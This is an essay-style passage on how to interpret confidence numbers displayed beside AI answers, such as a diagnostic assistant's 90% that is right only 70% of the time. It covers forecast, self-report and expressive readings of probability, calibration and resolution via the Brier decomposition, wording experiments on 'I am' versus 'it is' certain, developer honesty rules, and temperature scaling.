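The two accounts can also disagree outright. Levinstein compares two people's confidence in a true claim and in its denial. The first gives 0.99 to the claim and 0.01 to the denial, and the second gives 0.50 to each. The second person is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one of the two statements given 0.50 is true. The first is not perfectly calibrated but is much closer to the truth, with a penalty of 0.0001 for the claim, compared with 0.25 for the second.

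### Expressing a degree of belief

Swanson reports that many theorists respond to the raffle puzzle by treating probability talk as a signal of the speaker's attitude. On this expressive account, "there's a 70% chance of pneumonia" expresses a degree of belief, somewhat as "ouch" expresses pain, and has no truth condition.

Both the forecast and self-report readings tie the number to a state of mind, but the self-report reading treats it as a factual claim that can be false. Van Fraassen illustrates the difference with a man who says "I promise to give you a horse" and never delivers it. Accused of breaking a promise, the man answers that he merely lied when he said he was promising. The excuse fails because saying those words in the ordinary way is making the promise, whatever else it reports. Van Fraassen thinks that "it seems likely to me that it will rain" similarly expresses a judgment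 first of all, though it may also imply a fact about the speaker's mind.

A judgment that is neither true nor false can still be a bad one. Van Fraassen asks whether it was reasonable when the speaker made it and whether later events vindicated it. He compares it with deciding to spend an evening at the theatre, which can be sensible given the reviews even if the play is dull. For probability judgments, he takes vindication to be calibration over many cases. He therefore applies the expressive account to a single forecast but uses frequencies to assess a year of forecasts.

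The expressive account has trouble explaining probability language inside longer sentences. Swanson points out that this language combines with other language in systematic ways, which a theory of meaning has to explain. A hospital protocol might read "if pneumonia is more than 70% likely, start antibiotics". Its writer isn't expressing any confidence that a particular patient has pneumonia, so "more than 70% likely" must contribute something else to the sentence. The expressive account is easier to apply to a percentage shown on its own beside an answer, but doctors will use that number in rules like this one.

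Reading the number as a forecast requires someone whose degree of belief it expresses. It is uncertain whether language models have degrees of belief, as Keeling and Street concluded, and in a medical case the designer who adds the number may have no opinion about the patient.

The accounts give different answers to a doctor who complains that the 0.90 on the screen was false:

| Account | What "false" means | Can a single displayed number be false? | The 0.90 shown for a patient who does have pneumonia |
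|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | The share of right answers among those marked 90% is not about 90% | Yes, because of the group it belongs to | False |
| Accuracy | Nothing exact; numbers are closer to the truth or further from it | No, but it can be inaccurate | Closer to the truth than 0.70 |
| Expressive | Nothing; a number can be insincere or unreasonable | No | Neither true nor false |

If people read the number as a forecast and call an overconfident display false, they are relying on the frequency account of probability. That account is reasonable for a product that gives and records thousands of answers, but it makes a display's truth depend on calibration, which is a weak standard.

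### What a calibrated display can leave out

Yona and colleagues describe a system that marks every answer 60% and is right 60% of the time. They note that it is perfectly calibrated. On the frequency account, every number it displays is true. A user with a hundred answers knows that about sixty are right, but not which ones. A note in the manual giving the system's overall accuracy would be just as informative.

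The system lacks discrimination, like the forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day. In *On Individual Risk* (2014), Dawid considers such a forecaster in a place where it rains every other day. A constant forecast of 50% is calibrated there, although anyone who knew yesterday's weather could predict tomorrow's perfectly.

A single displayed value can have the same weakness. Levinstein imagines someone who is 70% confident in each of many claims. Half are about the weather in Bristol, and 90% of those are true. The other half are about toadstools, and 50% of those are true. Overall, 70% of the claims are true, so the 70% is calibrated. But displaying 90% for the weather and 50% for the toadstools would be calibrated too. On the frequency account, then, 70% and 90% are both true displays for the same claim about Bristol. The hospital's 0.70 could be just as coarse if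 half the patients in that group had a 90% chance of pneumonia and the other half a 50% chance.

### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score takes account of both calibration and discrimination, and Murphy, the meteorologist who distinguished the three kinds of good forecast, showed in 1973 how to separate them. Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, describes the parts as uncertainty, resolution and miscalibration. To calculate them, put all the answers that carry the same displayed number into one group:

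Brier score = Σ (n_k / N)(c_k − a_k)² − Σ (n_k / N)(a_k − a)² + a(1 − a)

Group k has n_k answers marked with confidence c_k, and a share a_k of them is right. N is the total number of answers, and a is the overall share that is right.

The first sum is the miscalibration, the average squared gap between the displayed number and the share of right answers. It is zero for a calibrated display. The second sum is the resolution, which measures how far the groups' accuracies are from the overall accuracy. It has a minus sign because more resolution lowers the penalty. The final term is the uncertainty, which depends only on how often the system is right.

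Three hypothetical systems are each right 60% of the time. System A marks every answer 60%. System B marks half of its answers 90% and the other half 30%, and those numbers match how often the answers are right. System C sorts the answers into the same halves as B but marks them 100% and 80%.

| System | Uncertainty | Resolution | Miscalibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 60% | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
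| B: 90% and 30% | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.15 |
| C: 100% and 80% | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.28 |

A and B are equally well calibrated, but B has a much better score because its numbers separate good answers from bad ones. C separates them as well as B but has the worst score of the three. On the bet measure of discrimination that Sarfati and colleagues explain, B and C both score about 81%, counting a tie as half a win, and A scores 50%, the same as a coin flip. A user who learned how C behaves could get the same information from it as from B, but experience with A would not help.

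Differences like the one between A and B occur in real systems. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence, agreement among repeated answers, and a signal taken from inside the network. Their expected calibration errors were 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037, too close to tell apart statistically. But agreement among repeated answers had more than double the resolution of stated confidence. Someone who chose between those two displays by calibration error would have no reason to prefer either. The three calibration errors come from somewhat different sets of questions, so the comparison is rough.

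Pohle found the same pattern in economic forecasts when he applied the decomposition to average forecasts of US inflation and growth from a survey of professional forecasters. The forecasts showed no sign of miscalibration, but those for the next quarter were much worse than those for the current quarter because they had less resolution.

Yona and colleagues report that language models answering factual questions mostly have a discrimination between 0.70 and 0.85 on the bet measure. They also simulated a well-calibrated model that had a discrimination of 0.71 and gave wrong answers 25% of the time. To cut its errors to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers, the model also had to withhold 52% of its right answers. At a discrimination of 0.85, it still had to withhold about 28% of its right answers, and that share fell below 5% only at 0.95 or more.

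Calibration and boldness are both virtues in a forecast, but bold, varied numbers are harder to keep calibrated than cautious ones. Van Fraassen compares this with ordinary scientific theories, which are more likely to be false the more information they contain.

### Whether a good record helps the listener

Höltgen uses an umbrella example to show what calibration does for someone who acts on forecasts. Carrying an umbrella on a dry day causes 1 unit of annoyance, and getting wet without one causes 3, so carrying the umbrella is worthwhile whenever the chance of rain is above 25%. The example compares three forecasters over 100 days, 30 of them rainy.

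Suppose it rains on 30 of 100 days, and a listener loses 1 point by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 3 points by getting wet. A forecaster who says 30% every day is calibrated. The listener carries the umbrella every day and loses 70 points over the 70 dry days. Another calibrated forecaster says 50% on half of the days and 10% on the rest. The listener now carries the umbrella on 50 days, 25 of them dry, and gets wet on 5 of the other days, losing 25 + 15 = 40 points. The listener can correctly work out the total loss in advance from either set of forecasts, but the second set makes the loss smaller because it better separates rainy days from dry ones.

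The third forecaster separates the days just as well, but says 80% and 30% when the true chances of rain are 50% and 10%. Both forecasts are above 25%, so the listener goes back to carrying the umbrella every day and pays 70. This supports Höltgen's argument that calibration leads to better decisions when discrimination stays the same.

In *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985), the statistician and philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld asked whether calibration gives listeners a good reason to rely on one forecaster's probabilities over another's. He concluded that it mostly does not.

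He argued that long-run calibration can't decide between forecasters whose opinions are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. A theorem that Dawid proved in 1982 implies that a coherent forecaster who learns the outcomes along the way is almost certain of being calibrated in the end. Two such forecasters can therefore disagree about tomorrow's rain while both fully expect a perfect record, and the listener can't use that expectation to choose between them. Dawid draws a milder conclusion, that calibration is a "sanity check". Passing it proves little, but a forecaster who fails it has seen something happen that should have been practically impossible.

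Dawid's version fits the diagnostic assistant better. Nothing guarantees that an AI model's estimates are coherent, and a deployed model often doesn't learn which of its diagnoses were wrong, so its record is informative. The gap between 90% and 70% in the hospital's records discredits the assistant's raw estimates, but closing the gap would not show that the estimates were very useful.

Another problem with short records, according to Seidenfeld, is that questions can be connected. If a model's answers to a hundred questions all depend on the same mistaken belief about a drug, they will be wrong together, so they are closer to one test than to a hundred. In his view, a calibration curve that ignores such connections is useless for correcting the forecaster.

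Grading forecasters on calibration over a short period also gives them a reason to hedge. The frequency of an outcome in a large, mixed group is easier to predict than its frequency in the small group most relevant to the case at hand, so a forecaster can protect their record by ignoring relevant evidence. A forecaster who can tell 50% days from 10% days would be safer saying 30% every day, and the listener with the umbrella would pay 70 instead of 40. The Brier score removes that incentive, because saying 30% every day scores 0.21 on average, which is worse than the 0.17 from using the evidence.

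## Which reading a display carries

Suppose a doctor complains that an assistant's 90% confidence display was false, and the designer replies that it correctly reported the model's estimate. The doctor is right if the display was a forecast that the answer was correct, and the designer is right if it was a report of the model's own estimate, so settling the dispute requires determining which reading the display carried.

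The words around the number, the definition in the product's documentation, and users' interpretations of the display are all evidence of which reading it carries. These can conflict, as when a manual defines the score as agreement among twenty runs but every doctor on the ward treats it as the chance that the patient has pneumonia.

### "I am 70% certain" and "there is a 70% probability"

Psychologists have studied a similar question with human speakers. In a 1982 essay, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky separated internal uncertainty, which people attribute to their own minds (did I get that trivia question right?), from external uncertainty, which they attribute to the world (will the home team win?). They suggested telling the two apart by whether "the probability is" or "my probability is" sounds more natural. In *Comment on Løhre & Teigen (2016)*, Fox and Ülkümen (2017) point out that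 the essay relied on readers' intuitions and had no data.

*There is a 60% probability, but I am 70% certain* (Løhre and Teigen, 2016) reports five studies. Two compared "I am X% certain" with "It is X% certain", two compared first-person certainty with an impersonal probability, and one used all three wordings. People judged the first-person version more personal and held the speaker more accountable for it. They judged the impersonal versions more objective and reliable.

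The wording also changed the minimum probability that participants thought a doctor needed before recommending a new treatment, which was 60% in the impersonal wording and about 69% in the first person. Someone with those thresholds would recommend the treatment after "there is a 65% probability" but not after "I am 65% certain".

Løhre and Teigen concluded that the grammatical subject ("I" or "it") indicates to listeners where the uncertainty comes from, and that it is perhaps more important than the choice between "certain" and "probability". Fox and Ülkümen objected that none of the five studies had varied the two independently. In their theory, the choice of term matters because people use words like "sure" and "certain" for uncertainty that comes from gaps in someone's knowledge, and words like "chance" and "probability" for uncertainty that comes from randomness.

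To separate the two effects, the study had 192 people rate eight sentences that each gave an 80% chance of rain tomorrow. Each person rated every sentence on two four-point scales. The first ran from the speaker's own subjective opinion (1) to objective facts, computation or consensus (4). The second ran from the view that most of the current signs point to rain tomorrow (1) to the view that it usually rains after signs like these (4). A high score on the second scale is close to the frequency account of a forecast.

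| Sentence about rain tomorrow | Opinion (1) to objective (4) | This case (1) to how often (4) |
|---|---|---|
| I am 80% certain | 2.22 | 2.28 |
| It is 80% certain | 3.04 | 2.28 |
| I think there is an 80% probability | 2.01 | 2.46 |
| There is an 80% probability | 3.12 | 2.38 |

The other four sentences, with "sure" and "chance", gave similar results. Replacing "I" with an impersonal subject changed a sentence's rating by about one point on the first scale and made no reliable difference on the second. Replacing a confidence word with a likelihood word changed the rating by 0.13 points on the second scale and made no reliable difference overall on the first. Fox and Ülkümen concluded that neither choice is more important, because they affect different things.

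The 0.13 effect is statistically significant but tiny. Fox and Ülkümen invented the second scale for this study and suggest that its unfamiliarity may explain part of the gap between the two effects. Even so, replacing "confidence" with "likelihood" in a display probably won't do much to make doctors think about how often such answers are right. The first-scale ratings are also limited because everyone saw all eight sentences, and someone who reads only one may not notice the contrast. "I am 80% certain" scored 2.22, near the middle of the scale, so people didn't take it only as information about the speaker.

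Teigen and Løhre replied that listeners use the subject of the sentence to tell who or what is uncertain. They also objected that "I think there is an 80% probability" has two subjects and two expressions of uncertainty, so it is a poor match for "I am 80% certain". Another set of four experiments, also from 2017, avoided the problem by using only phrases built on "certain", such as "I am not certain" and "It is not certain".

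In one study, 131 students at a Norwegian university chose the more natural wording, "I am" or "It is", for ten statements. For facts that anyone could look up, such as whether Toulouse is in France, they chose "I am" 88% of the time. For predictable future events, such as a coming football match, they chose it 64% of the time. For whether Robin Hood really lived, which nobody can settle, most chose "It is". If "It is" signals objectivity, as Fox and Ülkümen propose, people should prefer it for established facts, but these students preferred "I am".

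Another of the experiments is a problem for the rival theory. In it, 61% of people chose "I am" for a dice result with an 83% chance, but only 40% did for a result with a 50% chance. The uncertainty comes from the same die in both cases, so the pronoun must partly reflect how sure the speaker is.

The other two experiments tested listeners. In the larger one, 256 French speakers read football predictions worded with either "I am" or "It is". Both wordings conveyed the same probability of winning, but readers thought the "It is" predictions were more informative and more likely to be based on statistics. In the smaller one, with 81 students, "I am" made an expert seem more knowledgeable, while "It is" did so for a novice.

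### First-person doubt from software

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested the same contrast on AI answers in *I'm Not Sure, But*. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Some people had no AI help, and the rest saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on half of the questions. One group saw plain answers. Two other groups saw doubt expressed in half of the answers, either in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", or impersonally, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems".

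People who saw first-person doubt had less confidence in the system's answers, agreed with them less often and got more questions right than people who saw plain answers. Kim and colleagues attribute the gain in accuracy to people following fewer wrong answers. Impersonal doubt had weaker effects in the same direction, and they were not statistically significant. This doesn't prove that the two wordings differ in their effects, since an effect that just misses significance can be almost as large as one that just reaches it.

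It does fit how people respond to human speakers. In *How to admit uncertainty and still be trusted*, Løhre and Teigen (2020) found that people accept uncertainty about a decision more readily when the decision maker says "It is uncertain" than "I am uncertain". However, "I am uncertain" was acceptable when the decision maker wanted to postpone the choice and gather more information.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on answers introduced by different phrases. The strength of the phrase made a large difference, and whether it used "I" made almost none. People relied on the answer 96% of the time after both "I am certain it's" and "With complete certainty it's", but only 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 8% after "It is not clear, maybe it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, so each probably comes from about 25 judgments, and a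 four-point gap could be one person.

Kim and colleagues also describe an experiment by Zhang and others that compared "I think" with "ShapeBot thinks", and "thinks" with "knows", for a system named ShapeBot. Both changes affected how much people relied on the system. "ShapeBot thinks" is the closest of these wordings to a label like "model confidence", since it refers to the system in the third person.

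None of this shows which reading people used. In the medical experiment, people treated a statement about the system ("I'm not sure") as a reason to doubt a claim about medicine. They may have heard it as a forecast that the answer was likely to be wrong, or as a report of the system's state and assumed that a system in that state makes more mistakes. Both would make them follow fewer answers. A test would need a case in which the display is right on one reading and wrong on the other. For example, researchers could show people a display of 90% from a model with an internal estimate of 0.90, let them learn that such answers are right 70% of the time, and ask whether the display was wrong.

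One argument for reading a display as a forecast is based on what users want. Kim and colleagues warn that the probability of a model generating some text may not be what people expect when they think of uncertainty. The chance that the output is factually correct, or meets the user's needs, might be more useful to them. But a user who wants a forecast may still get a report of the model's own estimate, just as someone who asks a stranger for the time may be told what the stranger's watch shows.

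### From sentences to labels

Labels on real displays are rarely full sentences. "Model confidence: 90%" has no verb or pronoun, but the word "model" shows whose confidence it is, much as "my" does in "my probability is". By Kahneman and Tversky's test, the label describes something internal to the model. "90% likely correct" is impersonal, uses a likelihood word and is about the answer. The closest sentence in the rain experiment is "there is an 80% probability", which people rated as the most objective of the eight.

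If labels affect readers the way sentences do, a hospital could change treatment decisions by editing only the label. Doctors might act on "65% likely correct" but want a higher number if the label is "model confidence". This extrapolates from how people react to other people. They may react differently to software, and the experiment with experts and novices suggests that the effect would depend on how competent the doctor thinks the model is.

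A display that shows only "Confidence: 90%" is hard to classify. The word "confidence" may not favour the self-report reading, since the Norwegian students preferred "I am certain" for facts that someone could check. Whether a patient has pneumonia is such a fact, so a radiologist who says "I'm 90% sure it's pneumonia" is using the natural wording for a claim about the patient's lungs. A designer who writes "confidence" may be doing the same.

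### What developers have put in writing

Documentation can make clear which reading a short label carries, as the Met Office's explanation of its rain percentages did. But readers have to be able to see the explanation. The rescaling formula in *Chester* is in a technical paper, and no doctor at the screen could guess it. The explanation also has to be consistent, unlike the instructions in the clinician experiment with the photographs, which mixed the two readings.

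A definition in a manual doesn't change what a display's words plainly mean. If the manual defines "likely correct" as the share of twenty runs that agree, a doctor who reads "90% likely correct" is still being told how likely the diagnosis is to be right, and the definition explains how the designer arrived at that claim.

Language models also express confidence through the wording of their answers, and their developers have published rules for this. The calibration entry in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should behave, states that Claude should have "calibrated uncertainty in claims based on evidence and sound reasoning" and avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has".

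The first requirement concerns the estimate Claude forms, and the second concerns whether what Claude tells people matches that estimate. When both are met, the two readings give the same number. The hospital assistant meets only the second, because its estimate of 0.90 is badly calibrated. If it wrote "I'm 70% sure" while its estimate was still 0.90, it would fail the second too. The entry therefore supports reading the assistant's statement of confidence as a self-report, and the way to fix a bad estimate is to form a better one.

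Anthropic wants Claude never to try to create false impressions "of itself or the world", including through technically true statements. Suppose a Claude model knew about the hospital's records and wrote "my confidence is 90%" without mentioning them. The sentence might be a true report about the model, but it would leave the doctor with a false impression about the patient. By Anthropic's rules that could count as deception, so even when its self-report is true, the model is still responsible for the forecast people will draw from it.

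Anthropic limits these rules to Claude's own sincere, first-person assertions, so they apply to "I'm about 90% sure" in a reply but don't directly apply to a percentage that a hospital's software calculates and prints beside it. Anthropic's tarot example is still relevant to the printed number. Claude can explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the framework is clear from context. The same allowance could cover a display of sample agreement if doctors knew that was what it showed, but not if only the manual's author knew.

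OpenAI's text supports the same conclusion, in less detail. In October 2026 OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the company's public description of how its models should behave, now organised around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes one of them, honesty and transparency, as being truthful about "what the model knows, does and is uncertain about". The model's uncertainty is part of its own state, which fits the self-report reading. "Knows" fits it less well, because whether the model knows something also depends on whether it is true.

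In the same summary, the value of care includes doing work that people can rely on. A doctor can rely on a displayed number only if it is a decent forecast, so OpenAI also has a reason to value accuracy, but under care rather than honesty. This position is probably not new, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice.

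Both companies therefore treat honesty about confidence mainly as a match between the confidence a model expresses and the confidence it has. They wrote their rules for statements the model itself makes, which leaves open whether a separate number on the screen is one of those statements.

### Do two displays disagree?

Ennis (2005) argues in *Probably* that the word "probably" must do more than report the speaker's degree of belief. Suppose one person at a horse race says "Probably the horse will win" and another says "Probably the horse will not win". These two people disagree. But if they were only reporting their degrees of belief that the horse will win, say 0.9 and 0.1, each could accept the other's report as accurate, and they would have nothing to disagree about.

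A doctor might use two diagnostic tools on one patient, one to read the X-ray and the other to read the blood test. If the screens show "pneumonia: 90% likely" and "pneumonia: 10% likely", the doctor must resolve a conflict, and Ennis's argument seems to apply. If they show "model confidence: 90%" and "model confidence: 10%", the doctor would probably still say that the tools disagree, although both can be true reports of the models' confidence.

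The doctor's sense of conflict is weaker evidence against the self-report reading than it seems. If two watches in the same room show 3:10 and 3:25, people say that the watches disagree, and they are right to distrust at least one of them. Yet "this watch shows 3:10" and "that watch shows 3:25" are both true. Confidence numbers labelled as the model's can likewise conflict as guides to whether the answer is right, even if each is a true report of a model's own estimate.

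The argument from disagreement also counts against the frequency account of the forecast reading. On that account, the X-ray tool's "90% likely" and the blood-test tool's "10% likely" are each true if that tool's record matches the number. Both can be true at once, because the same patient can be among the cases the X-ray tool rates at 90% and among those the blood-test tool rates at 10%. If disagreement rules out the self-report reading because both reports could be true, it should also rule out the frequency account.

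People use confidence displays to reach a judgment about a particular patient, and neither a fact about the model nor a fact about a group of past answers fully captures that use. A doctor who sees two conflicting displays will treat them as competing advice, regardless of what makes each display true.

### Guarded assertion

Ennis uses the race to defend the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's idea that someone who says "S is probably P" is asserting that S is P, but guardedly. In Toulmin's words, "I commit myself guardedly", and so lend the claim only limited authority. Botting (2018), in *Toulmin's modal qualifiers*, explains the idea by separating what a speaker claims from the force with which they claim it. "It will rain" and "It will probably rain" make the same claim about rain, but "probably" weakens the speaker's commitment to it.

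This explains why the two people disagree about the horse in the race. One guardedly backs it, and the other guardedly backs the field. It also fits the layout of a confidence display well, since the answer, "pneumonia", is the claim, and the number beside it shows how firmly someone endorses it.

But Toulmin's idea is about the word "probably", and numerical probabilities work differently. Ennis points out that "Probably I will not roll a one" is inconsistent with "I believe I will roll a one". "The probability of rolling a one is one sixth" is consistent with that belief, although holding both may be irrational. Ennis also thinks Toulmin's account is supported by people's difficulty in saying what number "probably" stands for. A display gives a number, so it is like the statement that the probability is one sixth.

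Low numbers are also hard to read as guarded assertions. A system may list pneumonia at 40%, bronchitis at 35% and heart failure at 25%. If each number marked a guarded assertion, the system's makers would be asserting three rival diagnoses at once. The list is more naturally read as probabilities, with no assertion until someone picks a diagnosis.

Botting accepts that people use "probably" to make guarded assertions but, following an objection from the philosopher John Searle, denies that this is what the word means. If it meant "I guardedly assert", then using it in the past tense should imply that someone made a guarded assertion in the past, and it doesn't. Likewise, a hospital log that records a 90% chance of pneumonia last Tuesday doesn't commit anyone to saying the patient has pneumonia today. Botting suggests that "probably" always refers to a probability, understood as a relation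 to all the evidence. For the hospital patient, that evidence includes the assistant's record, which would favour 0.70 over 0.90.

Toulmin's idea is still useful because it raises the question of who is making the commitment. A model can't be held responsible for a wrong diagnosis the way a vendor or hospital can. If the number shows how strongly the hospital commits to the answer, the hospital should base it on the evidence it has. A hospital whose records show that such answers are right 70% of the time overcommits if it displays 90%, whatever the model's estimate.

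### A forecast that expresses an estimate

The two readings may be compatible. Someone who says "It's raining" makes a claim about the weather and also expresses a belief that it's raining. Botting makes a similar point about "It will probably rain this evening". He argues that the sentence doesn't report the speaker's confidence, though a listener can validly infer something about that confidence from it. On a mixed view, someone who shows "90% likely correct" makes a forecast about the answer and also expresses an estimate of 0.90. The number's truth depends on the forecast, to the extent that a probability can be true. Whether anyone holds the estimate is a separate question that affects the display's sincerity.

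The mixed view explains why both the doctor and the designer sound reasonable. It also explains the middling score of "I am 80% certain" in the rain experiment, if listeners noticed both the speaker's opinion and the claim about the weather. But it fits some labels much better than others, which we can see by imagining that the hospital adds a line about its records under the number.

- "Model confidence: 90%. Answers like this one are right 70% of the time."
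- "90% likely correct. Answers like this one are right 70% of the time."

The first notice is coherent, and a careful hospital might print it. The second contradicts itself, so the doctor can't tell which half to believe. The label "model confidence" literally describes the model, and doctors infer a forecast because the number sits beside a diagnosis. The hospital can cancel that inference with one extra line. The label "likely correct" states the forecast itself, so an extra line can't cancel the forecast without contradicting the label.

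Here is how the test sorts the common wordings:

| Wording beside the answer | Can the hospital add that such answers are right 70% of the time? | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Model confidence: 90%" | Yes | Self-report, from which users will infer a forecast |
| "I'm 90% sure" | Yes, though a speaker who knows this should be less sure | Self-report in form, but speakers use it to make a claim about the answer |
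| "Confidence: 90%" | Unclear | Forecast by default, unless something nearby defines it otherwise |
| "90% likely correct" | No | Forecast, which also expresses an estimate |

The third row is a judgment call, because neither the wording nor any experiment described here settles it. The best reason for defaulting to the forecast reading is that designers put a number beside an answer to help people decide whether to rely on it, and only a forecast does that directly. A designer who means something else can easily add a few words, such as "agreement across 20 runs". If the designer leaves the label bare, they are responsible for the ambiguity, and it seems fair to hold the display to the reading its users need.

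The mixed view leaves open whose estimate a display expresses, a question that doesn't come up with human speakers. When a person says "It's 70% likely", the forecast and the estimate are both theirs. But a hospital might show "70% likely correct" beside a diagnosis when the model's estimate is 0.90 and the designer's, after checking the records, is 0.70. The wording doesn't require the estimate to be the model's, so the display can express the designer's. That reading is much harder to defend when a chatbot writes "I'm 70% sure" in its own reply, because the user has no reason to think "I" refers to the designer.

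## Correcting the number toward accuracy

A designer who knows that the diagnostic assistant is right 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence can replace 0.90 with 0.70 before a doctor sees it. Machine learning engineers routinely do this kind of recalibration. As a forecast, 0.70 is accurate for those answers as a group, though it is less accurate than 0.90 for some patients. As a report of the model's own estimate, it is 20 percentage points too low, unless the recalibration step counts as part of the system whose estimate is displayed.

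### Temperature scaling

The usual method, temperature scaling, works on log-odds, which express a probability as a number with no upper or lower limit:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 0.50 has log-odds of 0, and 0.90 has log-odds of ln 9, or 2.197. The designer divides the log-odds by a fixed number T, the temperature, and turns the result back into a probability:

displayed confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−log-odds / T))

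The hospital wants to display 0.70, which has log-odds of 0.847, so T has to be 2.197 / 0.847, or about 2.59. The hospital divides the log-odds of every other estimate by the same T.

| Internal estimate | Log-odds | Divided by 2.59 | Displayed confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.595 | 1.77 | 0.85 |
| 0.90 | 2.197 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 0.60 | 0.405 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | −1.386 | −0.53 | 0.37 |

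All the numbers move toward 50%, so estimates below 50% go up. Their order stays the same, so the correction can't improve discrimination. This is the same temperature that changes how often a language model names Fincher, but here the division happens after the model has chosen its answer, so the answer doesn't change. With several possible answers, the designer divides all the raw scores by T before converting them to probabilities, and the answer with the highest score still gets the highest probability.

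In practice, designers collect answers with known outcomes, on cases the model didn't see in training, and a program searches for the T with the lowest average logarithmic penalty. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the display gave to the actual outcome. For a display of 0.90, the penalty is 0.105 if the answer is right and 2.303 if it is wrong. If every answer in the collection had an estimate of 0.90 and 70% were right, the search would return a T of 2.59. Real collections contain many different estimates, so T is a compromise among them.

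The method dates from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which reported that image classifiers had become more accurate but less well calibrated. An old five-layer network's average confidence was close to its accuracy, but a 110-layer network's was far above its accuracy. The paper suggests that a large network soon gets nearly all its training examples right, and can then lower its training penalty only by becoming more confident. In one training run, the share of wrong answers on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the logarithmic penalty on those images rose.

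For a 110-layer network that sorts pictures into 100 categories, temperature scaling, which fits a single number, cut the expected calibration error from 16.53% to 1.26%. A correction with about ten thousand fitted numbers raised the error to 25.49% because it fitted the quirks of the sample. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still calls temperature scaling "the simplest and most effective" way to correct a model after training.

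A single divisor can't fix every kind of error, though. Suppose the assistant is right only 40% of the time when its estimate is 0.75. The hospital's divisor of 2.59 would turn 0.75 into 0.60, and no positive divisor can move a number across 0.50. An older method, Platt scaling, multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another. Multiplying by 1.14 and subtracting 1.66 would turn 0.90 into 0.70 and 0.75 into 0.40.

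Language models are harder to correct with temperature scaling than image classifiers are. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, applied it to a language model's confidence on five sets of factual questions. The calibration error fell from 0.357 to 0.185, but 69% of the wrong answers still had a confidence above 0.5.

### Closer on average

If the displayed number is read as a forecast that the answer is right, the hospital's correction makes a false number true, provided "true" means that about 70% of the answers marked 70% are right. The correction also lowers the average Brier score from 0.25 to 0.21, but it can still make the number worse for some patients.

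Suppose half of the patients with an estimate of 0.90 are young and half are old. The assistant is right about 90% of the young patients and 50% of the old ones, which is still 70% overall. The table shows the average Brier score for each display, where lower is better.

| Number shown | Young patients | Old patients | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 for everyone | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 for everyone | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
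| 0.90 for the young, 0.50 for the old | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Before the correction, the display was exactly right for the young patients. Afterwards it is 20 points too low for them, and their score worsens from 0.09 to 0.13. The average still improves because the old patients gain more than the young ones lose.

The 0.70 is accurate for the answers marked 70% as a whole, but not for those about young patients. Hu showed that every system that makes mistakes is miscalibrated for some group, so a display can't be required to be right for all of them. A sensible limit is what the hospital could have known. If nobody can tell young patients from older ones, 0.70 is the best available forecast for each of them. If the hospital's records include age and the designer ignored it, a doctor treating a young patient has a fair complaint.

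Temperature scaling can't use the patient's age because its only input is the estimate. Guo, Gu and colleagues also tested one of the methods that choose a different temperature for each question. It did slightly better, with a calibration error of 0.166, but 53% of the wrong answers still had a confidence above 0.5.

### When the new cases are different

A designer fits the correction to past answers and uses it on new ones. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues assume that both sets of answers come from the same population. If the populations differ, the correction may help much less or even do harm.

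*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much less a correction can help on sets of questions other than the one it was fitted on. The paper used isotonic regression, which replaces each stated confidence with the share of right answers near that level and never gives a higher confidence a lower replacement. On the trivia questions used for fitting, the language model Qwen3-14B was right 73% of the time, and the correction cut its calibration error from 0.178 to 0.013. On three other sets of questions, where the model was right only 26% of the time on average, the same correction cut the error by only about half, from 0.542 to 0.274.

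*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports a correction that made calibration worse on severely darkened images. The researchers fitted a temperature of 0.50 on clean images. A temperature below 1 raises high estimates, so 0.90 would become 0.99. The calibration error fell from 0.090 to 0.002 on clean images, but rose from 0.650 to 0.756 on severely darkened ones because the correction raised estimates that were already too high.

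### The corrected number as a self-report

On the self-report reading, a display of 0.70 means that the assistant's estimate is 0.70. The estimate is 0.90, so the display is false, even though the designer had good reasons for changing the number.

A display that gives the model's estimate as 0.70 when it is 0.90 is wrong, even though anyone who knows the divisor can multiply the log-odds of 0.70 by 2.59 and get 0.90 back. In the same way, a bathroom scale that shows "154 kg" for someone who weighs 70 kilograms is wrong, even though anyone who realises that the figure is in pounds can convert it. To recover the estimate, the doctor would have to know both that there is a divisor and what it is. With isotonic regression, even knowing the correction often isn't enough, because the method often gives the same replacement to several different estimates.

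A better defence is that the assistant consists of the network plus the correction step, so 0.70 is the whole assistant's estimate.

The 0.90 was also calculated from the network's raw scores, using a formula that turned them into probabilities with T set to 1. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues' correction multiplies the scores by 1/T just before that formula. Suppose one vendor sells an assistant with the multiplication built in, and another sells the same network without it and lets the hospital add it. Both screens show 0.70 for the same patient after the same arithmetic. It would be strange if one display were true and the other false because of who added the multiplication.

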